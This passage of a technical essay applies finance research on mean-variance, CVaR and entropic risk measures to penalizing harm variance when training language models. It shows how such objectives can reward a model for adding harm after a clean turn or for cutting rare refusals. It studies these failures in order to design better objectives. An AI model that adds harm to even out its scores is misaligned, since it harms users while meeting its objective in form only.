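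Li and Ng's method, called embedding, replaces the problem with one that has no variance term. Applied to harm, this means holding m fixed in the effective cost, like Xia and Yu's pseudo mean. With m fixed, the average effective cost is an ordinary expected cost, so dynamic programming can minimize it as long as it keeps track of the total harm so far. Xia and Yu's algorithm reproduces Li and Ng's solution for portfolios.

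The solution amounts to chasing a fixed target. Cui, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Time Consistent Behavioral Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation*, write out the formulas. With one risky asset and no interest, the amount to invest is

k · (G − X),

where X is current wealth, G is the target and k is the asset's average return divided by its average squared return. An investor far below the target invests a lot, and one close to it invests little. The target lies 1/(2λ) above the average final wealth, so it is the finance version of the turning point in the effective cost.

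Precommitment gives the lowest possible value of the objective as measured at the start, but the investor later has to carry out steps that look wrong at the time. Strotz suggested that such a person might have to make the commitment irrevocable or arrange a penalty for breaking it.

### Re-planning and backward induction

The opposite approach is to solve the problem again at each date and take only the first step of each plan. In the formulas of Cui and colleagues, the target then moves with the investor's wealth, staying ahead of it by an amount that depends on the time left but not on past gains or losses. Past results therefore no longer affect how much to invest. Each step looks best when the investor takes it, but only on the false assumption that the investor will follow the rest of that plan. Together, the steps may form a plan that nobody would have chosen.

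A third kind of investor knows that the later self will re-evaluate and plans for it. The last decision is whatever will look best at the end, the second-to-last is the best one given that last decision, and so on back to the start. Strotz described this as choosing "in the light of future disobedience". *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation* (Basak and Chabakauri, 2010) solved the mean-variance version explicitly. Economists call the result an equilibrium because it resembles a game between the investor's selves at different dates, in which no self can gain by changing only its own decision. The equilibrium investor still considers the variance of the conditional mean, but only in earlier decisions that can influence it, and no later self sacrifices anything to reduce it.

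In finance, backward induction tends to make investors more cautious. Fießinger and Stadje (2026), in *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market*, find that an equilibrium investor puts less into the risky asset than a precommitted one, especially over short periods. Cui, Li and Li (2018), in *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-Time Cone Constrained Markets*, point to numerical experiments in which the equilibrium investor gets a worse trade-off between average and variance, measured from the start, than the precommitted one. The gap narrows when rules such as a ban on short selling limit both investors.

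Re-planning and backward induction lead to the same choice in the two-turn conversation, because the model makes only one decision. To tell them apart, suppose the model also chooses how to open. It can open as before, with a first turn that brings 0 or 4, or it can open with a reply that always brings 5 and add nothing afterwards. With λ = 1, the three approaches give:

| Approach | Opening | Totals | Average | Objective at the start |
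|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Uncertain | 2 or 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Backward induction | Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Re-planning | Uncertain | 0 or 4 | 2 | 6 |

The re-planner picks the uncertain opening because it expects to add 2 units of harm after a clean first turn, which would make the objective 4. But when the clean turn comes, it adds nothing, so the uncertain opening really scores 6. The planner who uses backward induction foresees this and chooses the certain 5, so its foresight leads it to the most harmful of the three policies. The re-planner's policy has the worst objective value, yet it dominates the other two because it never does more harm than either.

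This example is built to make the point, and the plans can rank differently with other numbers. In the earlier case with h = 2.5, the precommitted plan is less harmful than re-planning. But a developer can't assume that a consistent planner is safer. Fießinger and Stadje note that other researchers have found paradoxes in time-consistent mean-variance investing, and that some are to be expected when a rule can prefer a dominated outcome.

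The inconsistency would disappear if the later decision maker still took into account the histories that didn't happen. Xia and Yu describe an approach by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that does this by planning for a population of cases at once. The state is then a probability distribution, and Bellman's principle holds again, but there are far too many possible distributions for the calculation to be practical.

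### Losing on purpose, and setting money aside

Lucky wins can push a precommitted investor's wealth past the target. The formula k · (G − X) then turns negative, and the investor bets against an asset that is expected to gain. Suppose a stake earns four times its size with probability 10%, earns its own size with probability 60%, and is lost entirely otherwise. The average return is 0.7 and the average squared return is 2.5, so k is 0.28. An investor who is 100 below the target stakes 28. The rare large win brings in 112, which puts wealth 12 above the target. The investor then bets 3.4 against the same asset, with an expected loss of about 2.4.

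Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a general hazard of penalizing variance. Someone who has done unexpectedly well early on may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. A language model that adds harm after a clean first turn is doing the same thing.

In *Better than dynamic mean-variance* (2012), Cui, Li and colleagues propose that the lucky investor take money out. Their revised policy is strictly better than the precommitted one, because it gives the same average and variance of final wealth and the investor also keeps the withdrawn cash. They also show that the precommitted policy fails a weaker standard than full time consistency. This standard allows the investor's trade-off between average and variance to change along the way, as long as each remaining part of the policy is efficient for some trade-off.

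The weaker standard is useful for conversations too. With h = 2.5, holding back after a harmful first turn makes sense to someone who weighs harm somewhat more heavily than before. But no positive weight on harm justifies adding 2 to the harm score after a clean first turn if helpfulness doesn't increase.

Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation*, shows that an investor can set money aside without losing efficiency if and only if the ordinary optimal strategy has some chance of ending above the target. In that case, the investor can set money aside and strictly improve the mean-variance trade-off of what is left. Černý adds that this is impossible in some standard market models, such as the continuous-time lognormal one, where the optimal strategy stays below the target.

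In the two-turn conversation, the equivalent of setting money aside is for the model never to add harm and for a clean conversation to be recorded as if its total were 2. The recorded totals are then 2 or 4, with the same average of 3 and variance of 1 as the precommitted plan, but the actual harm is 2 points lower half the time. With λ = 1, recording the clean conversation as 3 instead lowers the objective from 4 to 3.75, because the average rises to 3.5 but the variance falls to 0.25. A developer could therefore raise any total below a chosen floor to that floor before computing the mean and variance. The model would then gain nothing by adding harm below the floor, but it would also have no reason to avoid doing so unless a separate term penalized the average of the actual totals.

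Cui and colleagues developed their policy as a response to time inconsistency. Černý considers the connection accidental, since the same free cash can arise for an investor with a fixed quadratic utility, whose plans are consistent. The same thing happens in the conversation if m stays fixed at 3 and λ at 1, so that the loss for a total harm of c is always c + (c − 3)². After a first turn with no harm, adding nothing gives a loss of 9 and adding 2 gives a loss of 3. The model therefore adds harm, and it makes the same choice whether it decides at the start or halfway through.

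A rule can avoid dominance errors and still be time inconsistent. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with strictly monotone mean-variance preference* (Wang and Chen, 2025) studies a modified mean-variance rule that never ranks a dominated outcome first but is still time inconsistent. CVaR is also time inconsistent, according to Cui, Li and Li. The failure of monotonicity, which Czichowsky mentions as a possible cause of the inconsistency, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dominance errors and later choices that depart from the initial plan are separate problems, and fixing one does not by itself fix the other.

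### What the planner has to remember and compute

Past harm matters for minimizing average harm only if it changes what can happen next, but for minimizing the variance of total harm, the running total matters even when it doesn't. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with an example much like the two-turn conversation, using rewards instead of harm. The decision maker can stop with nothing or continue. Continuing gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then a choice between a second reward of 0 or 1. The aim is to get the highest average total with zero variance. A decision maker who remembers the first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so the total is always 1. One who doesn't remember it can't cancel out the variation and has to stop with nothing.

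A person who remembers does better by the mean-variance standard but gives up a reward after a lucky start. Always taking the second reward of 1 would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse, but the ban on variance rules it out.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that a planner that can choose at random needs only the current state and the running total, and that knowing the rest of the history brings no further improvement. A language model sees the whole conversation but not its harm scores, so it would have to infer the total from the text. Random choice helps when the variance has a fixed upper limit, because the planner can take a risky option as often as the limit allows. Xia and Yu prove that when the objective penalizes variance instead, as it does here, some plan without random choices is optimal, though it may have to depend on the history.

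Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even with full information, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of difficult problems. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns the list into a decision process. A coin toss either ends the process with a total of zero or starts a series of steps, one for each number on the list. At each step, the decision maker either adds that number to the total or subtracts it.

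The process ends at zero half the time, so a plan has zero variance only if its total is also zero the other half. For that, the numbers the plan adds must have the same sum as the numbers it subtracts. This is possible with 3, 5 and 8, by adding 3 and 5 and subtracting 8, but not with 3, 5 and 9. A fast way to find out whether a zero-variance plan exists would therefore also be a fast way to solve the division problem.

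Hard cases like these depend on exact cancellation between large numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis can approximate the best trade-offs in a reasonable time if the rewards are whole numbers of limited size, because the running total then takes few values. For example, ten turns with whole-number scores from −10 to 10 allow at most 201 totals. The problem stays hard even with small numbers if the planner can't use the running total. This difficulty is probably not the main obstacle for language models, because their training doesn't search for an exact optimum. A more practical concern is that training can get stuck at a poor local optimum, a problem that already affects single replies.

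### Which training methods resemble which approach

The finance papers don't discuss language models, so how their results carry over has to be inferred from which average each training method uses as m. If m is the average over conversations that share an opening, the method behaves like precommitment. If m is the average over continuations of the conversation so far, earlier harm drops out of the calculation, as it does in re-planning.

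Training on whole conversations is the clearest case of precommitment. Suppose the model talks to a simulated user several times from the same opening, and the developer adds up the harm in each conversation and trains every reply in it on the effective cost of that total. Suppose also that λ is 1 and the model almost never adds harm at the second turn, so m is about 2. A clean conversation has an effective cost of 0 + 2² = 4. Adding 2 points of harm after a clean start lowers this to 2 + 0² = 2, so training makes this more common. After a start that scores 4, the effective cost is 4 + 2² = 8 if the model adds nothing and 6 + 4² = 22 if it adds 2, so training strongly discourages further harm there.

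If λ is above 1/2, the gradient pushes the model toward adding harm after any clean start, however rarely the model already does so. At λ = 0.4, the gradient pushes this way only if the model already adds harm after more than a quarter of clean starts. The developer normally freezes the model's parameters before releasing it, so nothing undoes the result later, and the model keeps to its training plan without Strotz's penalty.

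Many developers instead split conversations into separate prompts, each containing the conversation so far, and sample a group of replies to each. If they score only the next reply, the method looks just one step ahead, which Czichowsky calls myopic. If they continue each conversation to the end and add up the remaining harm, the method is closer to re-planning. In both cases, the harm from earlier turns is the same for the whole group and has no effect, so the model has no incentive to offset a clean start with more harm later.

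However, the problem with rare refusals remains within each turn. If the model adds 2 to the harm score after 90% of clean starts, the second turn has the same scores and probabilities as the rare-refusal example. With λ = 1, training therefore again makes the safer reply less common.

Training also differs from the naive re-planner when the developer continues conversations to the end, because the sampled continuations show what the model really does later rather than what an initial plan would have it do. The first turn therefore adapts to that later behavior, and if training settles down, the result should be closer to the equilibrium found by backward induction. In the example with two openings and λ = 1, training could then lead to the opening that always brings 5. If the second turn never adds harm, training would lead there only if the model already used that opening more than 44%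 of the time.

Some algorithms also train a value model, which estimates the final score from a partial reply and can fit either approach. If the value model predicts the average effective cost of the finished conversation with m fixed, its estimates at successive tokens are consistent with one another and with the original plan. If it predicts the mean and variance of the harm to come separately, and the algorithm recombines them at every token, the algorithm starts a new evaluation each time.

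The same is true of guided decoding, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses predicted scores to choose among possible continuations as the model writes. A decoder that minimizes the predicted mean plus λ times the predicted variance at every step re-plans as it goes. This can help within a single reply. Once the opening words make it clear that a reply will be a refusal scoring 0, its predicted variance is zero, so the decoder chooses it over an answer that scores 2, however rare refusals are. A decoder that compares each continuation with an average fixed at the start would keep the original bias against rare refusals.

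Time inconsistency hardly matters for an ordinary single-turn reply that gets one score at the end. Training usually gives every token the same effective penalty, computed from the finished reply, so there is no second evaluation to conflict with the first. This holds even though the model writes one token at a time and the first few words often reveal how harmful the reply will be. The uncertainty also comes from the model's own sampling, so there is no outside event for it to compensate for. Time inconsistency can matter in a long task where the model calls tools and reads the results before continuing, even if the user sends only one message. Each result can make the task more or less harmful than expected, and the model can respond to it as it would to a user's next message.

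## How variance compares with coherent risk measures

Variance is one of many ways to reduce a spread of harm scores to a single number. Finance researchers often compare such measures by checking which axioms they satisfy. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms and called any measure that satisfies all of them coherent. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues that robots need coherent measures too, and that the popular mean-variance objective is a poor choice for robots.

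### The four axioms for harm scores

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. The risk measure is the size of the deposit. In the table, ρ is the risk measure, and C and D are harm scores that depend on the same random events.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for replies |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If C ≤ D in every case, ρ(C) ≤ ρ(D) | Making some replies safer and none worse never raises the risk |
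| Translation invariance | ρ(C + a) = ρ(C) + a | Adding a points of harm to every reply raises the risk by a |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kC) = kρ(C) for k ≥ 0 | Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the risk by ten |
| Subadditivity | ρ(C + D) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(D) | Two turns together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

This version of monotonicity compares scores case by case, whereas dominance compares only how likely each score is. For a measure that depends only on those probabilities, the two requirements are equivalent, because we can sort both policies' replies from least to most harmful and compare them in that order.

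Of the axioms for coherent risk measures, the mean-variance objective satisfies only translation invariance. Adding a constant to every score raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged, although Majumdar and Pavone list the objective as failing this axiom. The objective fails positive homogeneity because the variance grows with the square of the scale.

The mean plus λ times the variance fails subadditivity when the harm in two turns rises and falls together. Suppose each turn scores 0 or 2 with equal probability and the second turn always repeats the first. With λ = 1, each turn has a risk of 1 + 1 = 2. The total is 0 or 4, which has a risk of 2 + 4 = 6, so capping the risk of each turn at 2 doesn't cap the conversation's risk at 4.

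The example of the rare refusal already showed that the objective fails monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which a robot picks a controller that never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse.

Replacing the variance with K times the standard deviation fixes homogeneity and subadditivity, but not monotonicity. In the rare-refusal example, the model that refuses 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.6. Its risk is 1.8 + 0.6K, which exceeds the other model's risk of 2 once K is above 1/3. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, prove that a K below 1/h never ranks a dominated option first if no score is more than h standard deviations better than its average. The refusal is 3 standard deviations below the average, so the limit is again 1/3. In a group of n equally weighted replies, no score can be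 more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average, so with eight replies any K below 1/√7 (about 0.38) avoids ranking a dominated option first.

Some of the axioms matter more than others for harm scores. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, but a point on a cost model's scale has no such fixed meaning. Translation invariance, homogeneity and subadditivity involve adding or multiplying scores, while monotonicity depends only on their order. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity makes sense when a robot can't perform two tasks separately, such as keeping its torso upright and its gaze on a target. A measure that fails homogeneity or subadditivity may still suit a language model, but one that fails monotonicity can reward worse replies.

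### Three measures that respect dominance

CVaR is the average harm in the worst fraction α of replies. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give the standard formula:

CVaR(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α }.

The best z is the score that separates the worst fraction α of replies from the rest. At that z, a reply scoring c has an effective penalty of z + max(c − z, 0)/α. The penalty is constant up to z and then rises by 1/α per point, so a safer reply never gets a larger penalty. CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms.

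The threshold z is a common risk measure called value at risk. Limiting it is the same as limiting the share of replies that score above some level. It is monotone but not subadditive, and it ignores how bad the worst cases are. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one option has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the other has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The 70th percentile is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so the second has the lower value at risk at that level despite its 20% chance of a ten billion loss. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

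A measure closer to variance is the mean plus a multiple of the upper semideviation:

E[C] + κ · √E[max(C − E[C], 0)²], with κ between 0 and 1.

Only replies above the average contribute to the spread, but a refusal can still increase the spread by lowering the average, which leaves the ordinary replies further above it. Below the average, the effective cost has a slope of 1 − κa/s, where a is the average of max(C − E[C], 0) and s is the semideviation. Since a is never larger than s, the slope can't be negative when κ is at most 1.

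Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that this measure respects dominance for weights κ up to 1 and that no higher limit works for all distributions. In the rare-refusal example, the ranking is wrong at κ = 1.1, where the model that sometimes refuses scores 2.01 and the one that never refuses scores 2. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also note that the guarantee doesn't hold without the square root. The model that sometimes refuses then scores 1.8 + 0.036λ, which exceeds the other model's 2 when λ is above 5.6, ten times the limit for the variance.

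The entropic measure is

(1/θ) · log E[exp(θC)],

where θ is positive and sets the degree of risk aversion. Expanding it for small θ gives

E[C] + (θ/2) · Var(C) + (θ²/6) · E[(C − E[C])³] + …

With θ = 2λ, the first two terms are the mean-variance objective. The third term is negative when the largest deviations are on the safe side, so it offsets some of the variance penalty on a rare refusal. With all the terms included, the effective penalty on a reply with harm score c is proportional to exp(θc), which always rises with c, so the measure is monotone.

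The entropic measure isn't coherent, because doubling every score more than doubles the risk unless all the scores are equal. It therefore fails positive homogeneity and subadditivity. But it belongs to a broader class, the convex risk measures, which Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004), in *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, define by monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. Convexity means that

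ρ(tC + (1 − t)D) ≤ tρ(C) + (1 − t)ρ(D) for t between 0 and 1.

Convexity here concerns averaging two scores case by case, not a model that randomly follows one of two policies, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that mixing policies creates variance. The mean-variance objective is also convex in this sense, and monotonicity is the only one of the three conditions it fails.

### The closest monotone version of mean-variance

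Ruszczyński and Shapiro show that a coherent measure, under a mild continuity condition, is also a worst-case average. It is the highest average harm that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the replies within certain limits. For CVaR, the adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. The mean-variance objective has a similar form:

E[C] + λVar(C) = max over w of { E[wC] − E[(w − 1)²]/(4λ) }.

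Here w gives each reply a weight, the weights average 1, and the second term penalizes unequal weights. The best weight for a reply with harm score c is 1 + 2λ(c − m), where m is the average harm. This weight is also the slope of the reply's effective cost. It is negative for replies scoring more than 1/(2λ) below the average, and a change of probabilities cannot produce a negative weight.

The modified rule that Maccheroni and colleagues proposed, called monotone mean-variance, adds the condition that no weight is negative. If no reply is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule is equivalent to raising the lowest scores to a floor k and computing the mean and variance of the result. The floor solves

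E[max(C − k, 0)] = 1/(2λ),

which puts it exactly 1/(2λ) below the new average. In the rare-refusal example with λ = 1, the floor is 1.44. Refusals count as 1.44 instead of 0, and the model that sometimes refuses has a risk of 1.97, below the other model's 2. In the two-turn conversation, the formula gives the floor of 3 that lowered the objective from 4 to 3.75.

Maccheroni and colleagues prove that no monotone measure that agrees with mean-variance within the limit comes closer to it beyond the limit than theirs does. In one of their examples, an investor divides money between cash and a risky asset whose best payoff has a probability of 10%. If that payoff rises from 1.05 to 3 and nothing else changes, a mean-variance investor cuts their holding of the asset from 2.08 times their wealth to 0.06 times. An investor using the monotone measure stops cutting at 1.84 times.

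One remaining weakness is that making a reply even safer doesn't lower the measured risk once its harm is below the floor. Wang and colleagues fix this by requiring every weight to be at least some positive number ζ. If a reply has probability p, lowering its harm by one point then lowers the measured risk by at least ζp.

### The earlier examples under each measure

The next table gives the risk of the policies from the single-reply examples. The parameters are λ = 1, K = 1, κ = 1 and θ = 2, and CVaR covers the worst 10% of replies.

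| Measure | Always 2 | 2, or 0 in 10% | Always 3 | 0, or 10 in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1.80 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean plus variance | 2 | 2.16 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 2 | 2.40 | 3 | 4 |
| CVaR | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 2 | 1.99 | 3 | 3.85 |
| Entropic | 2 | 1.95 | 3 | 8.85 |
| Monotone mean-variance | 2 | 1.97 | 3 | 7.75 |

CVaR is the same for both models in the rare-refusal example, because refusals never fall among the worst 10% of replies. It therefore neither penalizes nor rewards refusals, and a developer who wants to keep them would have to add a term for average harm.

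Every measure except the plain average can rate replies that always score 3 as less risky than replies that usually score 0 and occasionally 10. The semideviation does so when κ is above 0.70, and the entropic measure when θ is above about 0.25, which corresponds to λ = 0.125. The variance penalty does so only when λ is above 0.22, so the entropic measure starts to favor uniform replies at lower risk aversion. Monotone mean-variance has the same threshold of 0.22, because at that λ no reply scores far enough below the average for the floor to matter. Measures that are coherent, or only monotone, avoid dominance errors but can still prefer uniform, moderately harmful replies.

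The measures also differ for a model that complies with 80% of harmful requests when harm is scored 0 or 1. With λ = 2, the slope of the mean-variance objective with respect to the compliance rate is −0.2, so training increases compliance. The slope of CVaR is zero, because the worst 10% of replies are all harmful until compliance falls below 10%. The slope is 0.31 for the entropic measure with θ = 4 and 0.22 for the semideviation measure with κ = 1, so both reduce compliance. The plain average has a slope of 1, so it reduces compliance faster than any of them.

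### Advantages of variance

Variance uses every sampled reply, while CVaR is unaffected by differences among the replies below its threshold. In a group of eight replies, the worst 10% is less than one reply, so the obvious estimate of CVaR is the group's highest score. For the policy that scores 10 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, 43% of groups contain no 10, so the estimate averages 5.7 when the true CVaR is 10. The usual sample variance, which divides by seven instead of eight, averages 9, the true variance.

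This advantage has limits. The sample variance is also zero in the 43% of groups that contain no 10, and it is 12.5 in another 38%, so a single group gives a poor estimate of the true variance. Pooling replies from many prompts gives CVaR more samples, but it then measures the worst replies overall rather than the worst replies to each prompt. The entropic measure can be even harder to estimate, because a few very harmful replies can dominate it. With θ = 2, a reply scoring 10 gets about 485 million times the weight of a reply scoring 0.

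Variance is also easy to break down, because the law of total variance splits it exactly into the part within prompts and the part between them, or into the parts before and after a turn. A developer can use this split to see where the inconsistency in a model's replies comes from, even without using variance as a training objective. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Recursive Dynamic Deviation Measures and Risk Sharing* proves that variance is the only measure of spread that depends only on the distribution and can be built up recursively over time in this way.

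In finance, mean-variance choices are often reasonable. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 comparison by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 portfolios. Mean-variance mostly selected the same portfolios as second-order dominance, a criterion that rejects an option only if everyone who prefers more money and dislikes risk would choose another one. The main difference was that mean-variance kept some portfolios with low average return and low variance that the dominance criterion rejected. The equivalent for harm scores would be a model with high average harm and low variance.

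### Why coherence doesn't ensure time consistency

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and Pavone add two requirements. Time consistency means that if one plan is no riskier than another after every possible first step, it isn't riskier at the start. The local property, as they call it, means that a decision doesn't depend on events that can no longer happen. Violating these requirements can lead a robot to incur losses on purpose. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warned that penalizing variance can have this effect. A model that adds harm after a harmless first turn to even out the totals violates both requirements.

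CVaR also violates time consistency. Majumdar and Pavone describe a case in which the risk is acceptable after every possible first step but not at the start. The same can happen with harm scores. Suppose the limit is zero and a conversation starts in one of two equally likely ways. After one start, the final score is 1, −1 or −1 with equal probability, and after the other it is 10, −10 or −10. The average of the worst two thirds of scores is zero after either start, which meets the limit. But before the conversation starts, the worst two thirds are 10, 1, −1 and −1, which average 2.25 and exceed the limit.

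The inconsistency can also change what a model does. In the two-turn conversation, suppose the developer minimizes the average total harm in the worst half of conversations, minus the average helpfulness. The worst half consists of the conversations that started with a 4, so adding 2 after a clean start doesn't change that half's average harm. If the more harmful reply is more helpful by any amount h, the best initial plan includes it. But when the same objective is applied again after the clean turn, the extra 2 counts in full, and the reply is worth giving only if h is above 2.

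The local property is less compelling for a language model than for a single robot. The clean and harmful conversations both happen, with different users, so a developer has a reason to consider the whole distribution when choosing a policy.

*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that only the entropic family is time consistent among risk measures that are monotone and translation invariant, depend only on the distribution of outcomes, and assign positive risk to any possible loss. The family's only coherent members are the plain average, which it approaches as its parameter θ goes to zero, and the worst case, which it approaches as θ goes to infinity.

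The proof approximates any distribution with a long series of small coin tosses and a suitable rule for when to stop. The risk that a measure assigns to one small toss determines a value of θ. Time consistency means that the risk of the series follows from the risk of each toss, so the measure has to be entropic for every distribution.

The entropic measure is time consistent because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. If R is the entropic risk of C given the first turn, then exp(θR) = E[exp(θC) | first turn]. Applying the measure again to R therefore gives the entropic risk of the whole conversation.

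| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Time consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Mean plus standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Value at risk | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
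| Mean plus upper semideviation, κ ≤ 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Monotone mean-variance | yes | yes | no | no | no |

### Fixed thresholds and nested measures

One way to keep using CVaR over several turns is to choose z at the start and never update it. The objective is then an ordinary expected cost, so later decisions agree with the initial plan. Dang and Chen (2026) explain in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* that a precommitted CVaR investor effectively does this. But consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the two-turn conversation with z fixed at 4, adding 2 after a clean start adds no penalty, whether evaluated at the start or midway.

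Dang and Chen also report that when an investor updates the threshold at every date and plans for those updates, the resulting strategies depend little on the investor's wealth and often do little better than holding fixed proportions. As an alternative, they study the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals a fixed disaster level. Using a model fitted to 88 years of US market data, they find that time-consistent strategies based on this measure stay close to the precommitted ones. For the same average wealth, these strategies also protect better against the worst outcomes than time-consistent CVaR strategies do, but have a lower median outcome.

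The usual repair is a nested measure, which applies a risk measure one step at a time. For two turns with harm scores C₁ and C₂, it is

ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ | first turn)).

The inner part assigns a risk to the second turn for each possible first turn. The outer part adds that risk to the first turn's harm and measures the risk of the sum. For longer conversations, the calculation works backward from the last turn to the first. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this nested method for sequential tasks, using at each step either CVaR or a weighted average of CVaRs for different worst fractions. The resulting measure is time-consistent and has the local property, and under mild conditions every time-consistent measure has this form.

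They acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret. Nested CVaR depends on when the harm becomes predictable, so it is not simply the average harm in the worst 10% of conversations. Suppose a conversation has a 1% chance of a harm total of 10 and otherwise scores 0. If a single event decides the outcome, CVaR for the worst 10% is 1. If the user first raises a dangerous topic with probability 10%, and the model then gives a harmful reply with probability 10%, the distribution of totals is the same but nested CVaR is 10.

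Nested CVaR can become more cautious as the number of steps grows. If a developer applied it at every token, it would be at least as high as the harm score of any reply whose tokens each had a probability of 10% or more. A 20-token reply could meet this condition with a total probability of only 10⁻²⁰, so the measure could be close to the worst case even when very harmful replies almost never occur.

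## Experiments with variance penalties in small control problems

Researchers have tried variance penalties on many mazes and simulated robots. These tasks are useful because the researcher decides where the risk is. A typical maze has a short route through a square with a random reward and a longer route without one, so the researcher can easily see which route a trained agent takes. If it takes neither, the likely causes are an objective that ranks a bad policy above a good one, a gradient estimate that is too noisy to follow, or an algorithm that penalizes a poor approximation of the variance.

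The agent in these experiments maximizes E[G] − λVar(G), where the return, G, is the total reward in one attempt at the task (an episode). Because the experiments use rewards instead of harm scores, an unusually high return corresponds to an unusually safe reply.

### Estimating the gradient

With returns in place of harm scores, the variance gradient derived earlier becomes

E[G² · ∇log π] − 2 · E[G] · E[G · ∇log π],

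where ∇log π now covers all the actions in an episode. The product in the second term again needs two independent samples. If an algorithm used the same episode for both factors, the product would become G² · ∇log π, and the whole estimate would be −G² · ∇log π. That is the gradient of the average squared return with the wrong sign.

Tamar and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns from one episode at a time. It keeps running averages of the return and its variance and updates them much faster than the policy, so the averages are nearly correct for the current policy. It penalizes variance only above a chosen limit. Since the general problem is NP-hard, they prove only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum.

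One experiment modeled an investor who can keep money in a safe asset or lock it into one that pays more but may default. Maximizing the average return produced a risky policy with high gains, and limiting the variance to 20 produced a safer one with lower gains. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, produced a policy that almost never bought the risky asset. This caution probably comes from the objective rather than from a failure of training, since a ratio can become large just because its denominator is small.

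Even a correct estimate can be very noisy. Suppose every episode returns exactly 30, so there is no variance to reduce. The formula still gives each episode's ∇log π a weight of 30² − 2 · 30 · 30 = −900, and these contributions cancel only on average over many episodes. If every episode returned 10, the weight would be −100, so adding a guaranteed 20 points makes the noise nine times as large. Using (G − E[G])² as the weight gives the same gradient on average and removes this noise, but returns far from the average still get very large weights.

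### Per-step variance in the guarded maze

In 2023, Luo and colleagues compared several methods in a maze of 6 × 6 squares. Every move gives a reward of −1, except onto a red square on the short route, which gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The red square's reward also averages −1, but its variance is 157. The safe route takes ten ordinary moves before the agent collects the goal reward. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 moves.

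One of the methods, by Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, penalizes the variance of the rewards at individual steps instead of the variance of the return. This is easier to optimize, and with the right scaling the per-step variance is an upper bound on the variance of the return. But the two can differ greatly. On the safe route, the agent receives ten rewards of −1 and the goal reward. If the goal reward is 10, the per-step variance is 10. If it is 20, the per-step variance is about 36.4. The return is certain in both cases, so its variance is zero.

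The method uses the effective cost with the signs reversed for rewards. Apart from a constant, it replaces each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λyr,

where y is the average reward per step under the current policy. With λ = 0.2 and an untrained agent, a goal reward of 20 becomes about −61. The agent still goes to the goal, because the safe route now costs about 70 points in total and wandering until time runs out costs about 95. (Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.) A goal reward of 40 becomes about −281, and the agent learns to stay away from the goal.

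The failure comes from using a per-step objective in place of one based on the variance of the return. If the steps after an episode ends count as zero, the per-step objective with a goal reward of 40 is −0.29 for the safe route and −0.11 for wandering, so a better search would not have helped. The variance of the return is zero for both, and an objective that used it would choose the safe route, which has a return of about 30, compared with −95 for wandering.

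### Failures with the variance of the return

Luo and colleagues also tested three methods that penalize the variance of the return itself. The first estimates the gradient directly, using separate halves of each batch to estimate two factors that are multiplied together. The second is by Tamar and colleagues. The third, by Xie and colleagues, introduces an extra variable to avoid the product.

With a goal reward of 20, the direct method learned the safe route. Tamar and colleagues' method never reached the goal, and Xie and colleagues' method took the safe route much less often than the alternative Luo and colleagues propose. With a goal reward of 40, the direct method also failed to reach the goal. The larger reward doesn't change the variance of the safe route's return, so Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to the squared returns in the gradient.

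The objective could also have trapped the agent, even though it ranks the safe route first. Suppose the agent reaches the goal with probability p for a return of 30, and otherwise gets −100. The objective is then

−100 + 130p − λ · 130² · p(1 − p).

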